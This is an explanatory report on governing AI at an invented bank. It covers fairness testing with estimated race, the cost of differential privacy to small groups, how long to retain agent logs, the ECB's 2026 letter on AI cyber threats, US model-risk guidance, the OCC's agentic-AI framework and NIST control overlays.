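American lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for credit other than a mortgage, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can hide part of a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lending model approves 62% of group A and 54% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the estimate puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. The measured gap would then be 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.

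Measured rate for A: 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 54% = 60.4%

Measured rate for B: 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 62% = 55.6%

The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.8. Real errors are not random, and Chen and colleagues (2019) explained in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that estimates of this kind can also make a gap look larger than it is, because addresses help to predict both a person's race and whether a lender approves them. Estimates can still reveal a large disparity. The American tax authority does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues (2023) estimated it from names and addresses and found that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

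In Europe, the July amendment to the AI Act lets the bank process real sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. The bank should store those data apart from the loan files, under random identifiers, and keep the table that links the two on another system, so that a thief would have to break into both systems. The people who build the scoring model need only each group's totals, and the software should withhold totals for groups so small that they could expose an individual. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2018) showed how to test a model on encrypted attributes so that neither the company nor the regulator sees them, but this takes more computing and expertise than many banks would want to use for a monthly check.

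The responsible AI team should decide which data the test requires, and the AI security team should decide how to store them. If one team made both decisions, the bank would probably either not run the test or leave a list of its customers' ethnicities unprotected.

### Privacy that costs small groups more

The bank wants to fine-tune its agent on old customer letters and train the scoring model on loan records. Differential privacy would protect the people in both datasets, but the noise it adds reduces accuracy more for small groups.

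For example, if the bank reports how many borrowers defaulted and uses a privacy setting of ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 10 borrowers.

| Group | Borrowers | Defaults | True rate | Rate if the noise is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 20.1% |
| Beekeepers | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40% |

The same noise is negligible for salaried borrowers but doubles the apparent risk of lending to a beekeeper. Training a model has a similar problem. The usual method also limits how much any one record can change the model, which reduces the influence of the unusual records from which the model would learn about small groups.

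Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov measured the effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). A model that classified gender from photographs was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. But Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that private training no longer widened the gaps between groups in their medical image classifiers when they started with a model already trained on other data. This is encouraging for the agent, since its language model has already learned from a large body of text. It helps the scoring model less, because there is no comparable public collection of loan records.

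For the agent, the bank could first remove names and account numbers from the letters and then see whether it still needs the noise. For the scoring model, engineers should train versions at several privacy settings and report each group's error rate at each setting, because an average would hide the effect on small groups. The chief risk officer can set a limit in advance, for example that no group's error rate may rise by more than one percentage point. If every private version breaks the limit, the bank has to collect more records from the small groups, accept a weaker formal privacy guarantee and restrict access to the model instead, or stop using the model for those groups.

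### Logs that investigators want and privacy officers do not

The security operations team would like to keep every prompt, tool call and login for years, but EU data protection law allows the bank to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The agent's prompts contain a lot of personal data because customers explain why they cannot pay, and the reason may be a divorce or an illness.

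Replacing names with codes is worth doing but does not make the logs anonymous. De Montjoye and colleagues (2015) examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, without names, and could single out 90% of them from the place and day of four purchases. Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 ordinary characteristics, such as age and postcode, would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A bank's logs can contain both payment details and personal characteristics.

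The bank can split each record into a short entry and the full text. The entry lists the account, the tool it used, the time and the model version, along with a hash of each document the agent read. The full text goes into an encrypted store that two people must open together.

Deciding how long to keep the full text is harder. Deleting it after 30 days protects customers' secrets, but the bank then cannot consult it when investigating an attack that it hears about on day 84, as happened to one victim of OpenAI's agents. The short entries would still show which account the agent touched, and if the customer has kept the uploaded letter, its hash would prove that the agent read that letter. The bank might keep the full text for 120 days and the short entries for a year, and suspend deletion for the affected accounts as soon as anyone opens an incident. These periods are a judgement, and the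 bank should test them by running a mock investigation with only the short entries and noting which questions the investigators cannot answer.

### What the European Central Bank asked for

Supervisors have also divided up these risks, but differently from the bank's teams. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, chair of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro area banks, which the ECB supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) argues that new models can find software flaws and write working attacks so quickly that AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing risks, though it does not introduce entirely new ones.

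Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October. In the short term, Buch wants banks to protect the systems they expose to the internet, install patches faster, improve monitoring and AI-based defences, and check that their technology suppliers can keep up. Longer-term measures include replacing outdated systems and rehearsing recovery from fast, large-scale attacks. She accepts AI-based tools for finding flaws if the bank first assesses their benefits and risks and keeps the tools under human oversight.

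For the invented bank, this mostly concerns the thief with the stolen password. Buch does not ask whether the scoring model is fair or whether anyone has poisoned its training data. She comes closest when she tells banks to review their risk limits in light of their own use of such models. But the ECB (2026) told a member of the European Parliament in June that the risks of banks' own use of AI were a key element of its priorities for 2026 to 2028. It listed cyber resilience as a separate priority, dating from 2020.

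The letter could still affect the other two programmes. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027. Buch also offered to consider adjusting the timetable for fixing earlier findings, especially for work outside the letter's focus areas that relies heavily on technology-risk staff. If the bank's engineers drop the signature check on the scoring model to make time to install patches, the bank may satisfy the letter but become easier to attack in another way.

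The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) says that the ECB had begun assessing the plans by 9 November, and that more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI and 85% use generative AI. The banks are starting from a weak position. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the latest annual supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. Plans don't guarantee action, so the ECB will need to check later whether banks are installing patches faster.

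### American guidance on models and agents

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it concerns the American subsidiary. It recommends an inventory of models, testing before use, continued monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed.

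The scoring model clearly falls within this guidance, and the detector probably does if it produces statistical estimates. The customer-service agent falls outside it because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such tools.

The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, refusing the 2,000 self-employed people counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs the bank money, through lost business or a lawsuit. A validator could follow the guidance carefully and still treat the harm to the applicants as someone else's concern. In the same April bulletin, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*,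 2026). The laws against discrimination in lending still apply. The model guidance is not enforceable, but the agencies can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

For more than six months, the agent had no dedicated supervisory guidance, but regulators were still asking about such systems. Reuters reported in October that the agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

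On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) counts 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

The OCC's AI supervisory framework gives more weight to an agent's permissions than to its sophistication. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse an action. Staff can restore a repayment date that an agent has changed, but they may never recover a refund paid to a fraudster, so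 the bank should limit an agent's power to issue refunds more tightly than its power to change dates.

The framework spans the bank's three teams. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that it covers prompt injection, which belongs to AI security, and whether human overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, which belongs to the responsible AI programme. Human oversight is worth testing in practice. At the conference that ITPro covered, the security adviser Monica Verma described a company that made engineers approve every change by their AI coding tools. They got so tired of it that they taped down the enter key, though every change still counted as approved by a person.

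The OCC also recognises that a single test before release may not be enough when a supplier can change the model later. This risk is in the last row of the bank's table, and an examiner who asks about it will need one person to answer.

### NIST's control overlays

None of these documents gives the AI security team a detailed list of controls. NIST is working on one, in the form of overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of hundreds of security and privacy controls for any kind of computer system. An overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular situation. NIST began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the President's order.

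NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The bank's scoring model and detector would mainly need the overlay for predictive models, and its customer-service agent would mainly need the one for single agents.

The overlays are behind schedule. In its January outline for the predictive overlay, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two drafts for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. The project page, updated in October, offered only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlays are voluntary.

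The outline is already useful as a prompt for choosing controls. Its candidates include least privilege, provenance, integrity checks, prevention of data theft, event logging, differential privacy and minimal use of personal data in tests. Several of these conflict, as the bank has found, and it must still decide how much noise to add and how many days of logs to keep. The outline also assumes that the organisation has a working cybersecurity programme and a standard set of moderate-level controls. Given the ECB's findings, many banks should first check whether they have these.

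One of NIST's two examples is a tool that screens job candidates and learns from later interviews and hires. The overlay could help an employer confirm that only authorised recruiters supplied those results, but if the recruiters are biased, the tool will learn their bias from authentic records. NIST mentions bias once in the outline, as something a small configuration change might introduce, and wants organisations to analyse the effects of such changes. The bank could apply the same analysis when its supplier replaces the agent's language model, but only if it learns of the replacement.
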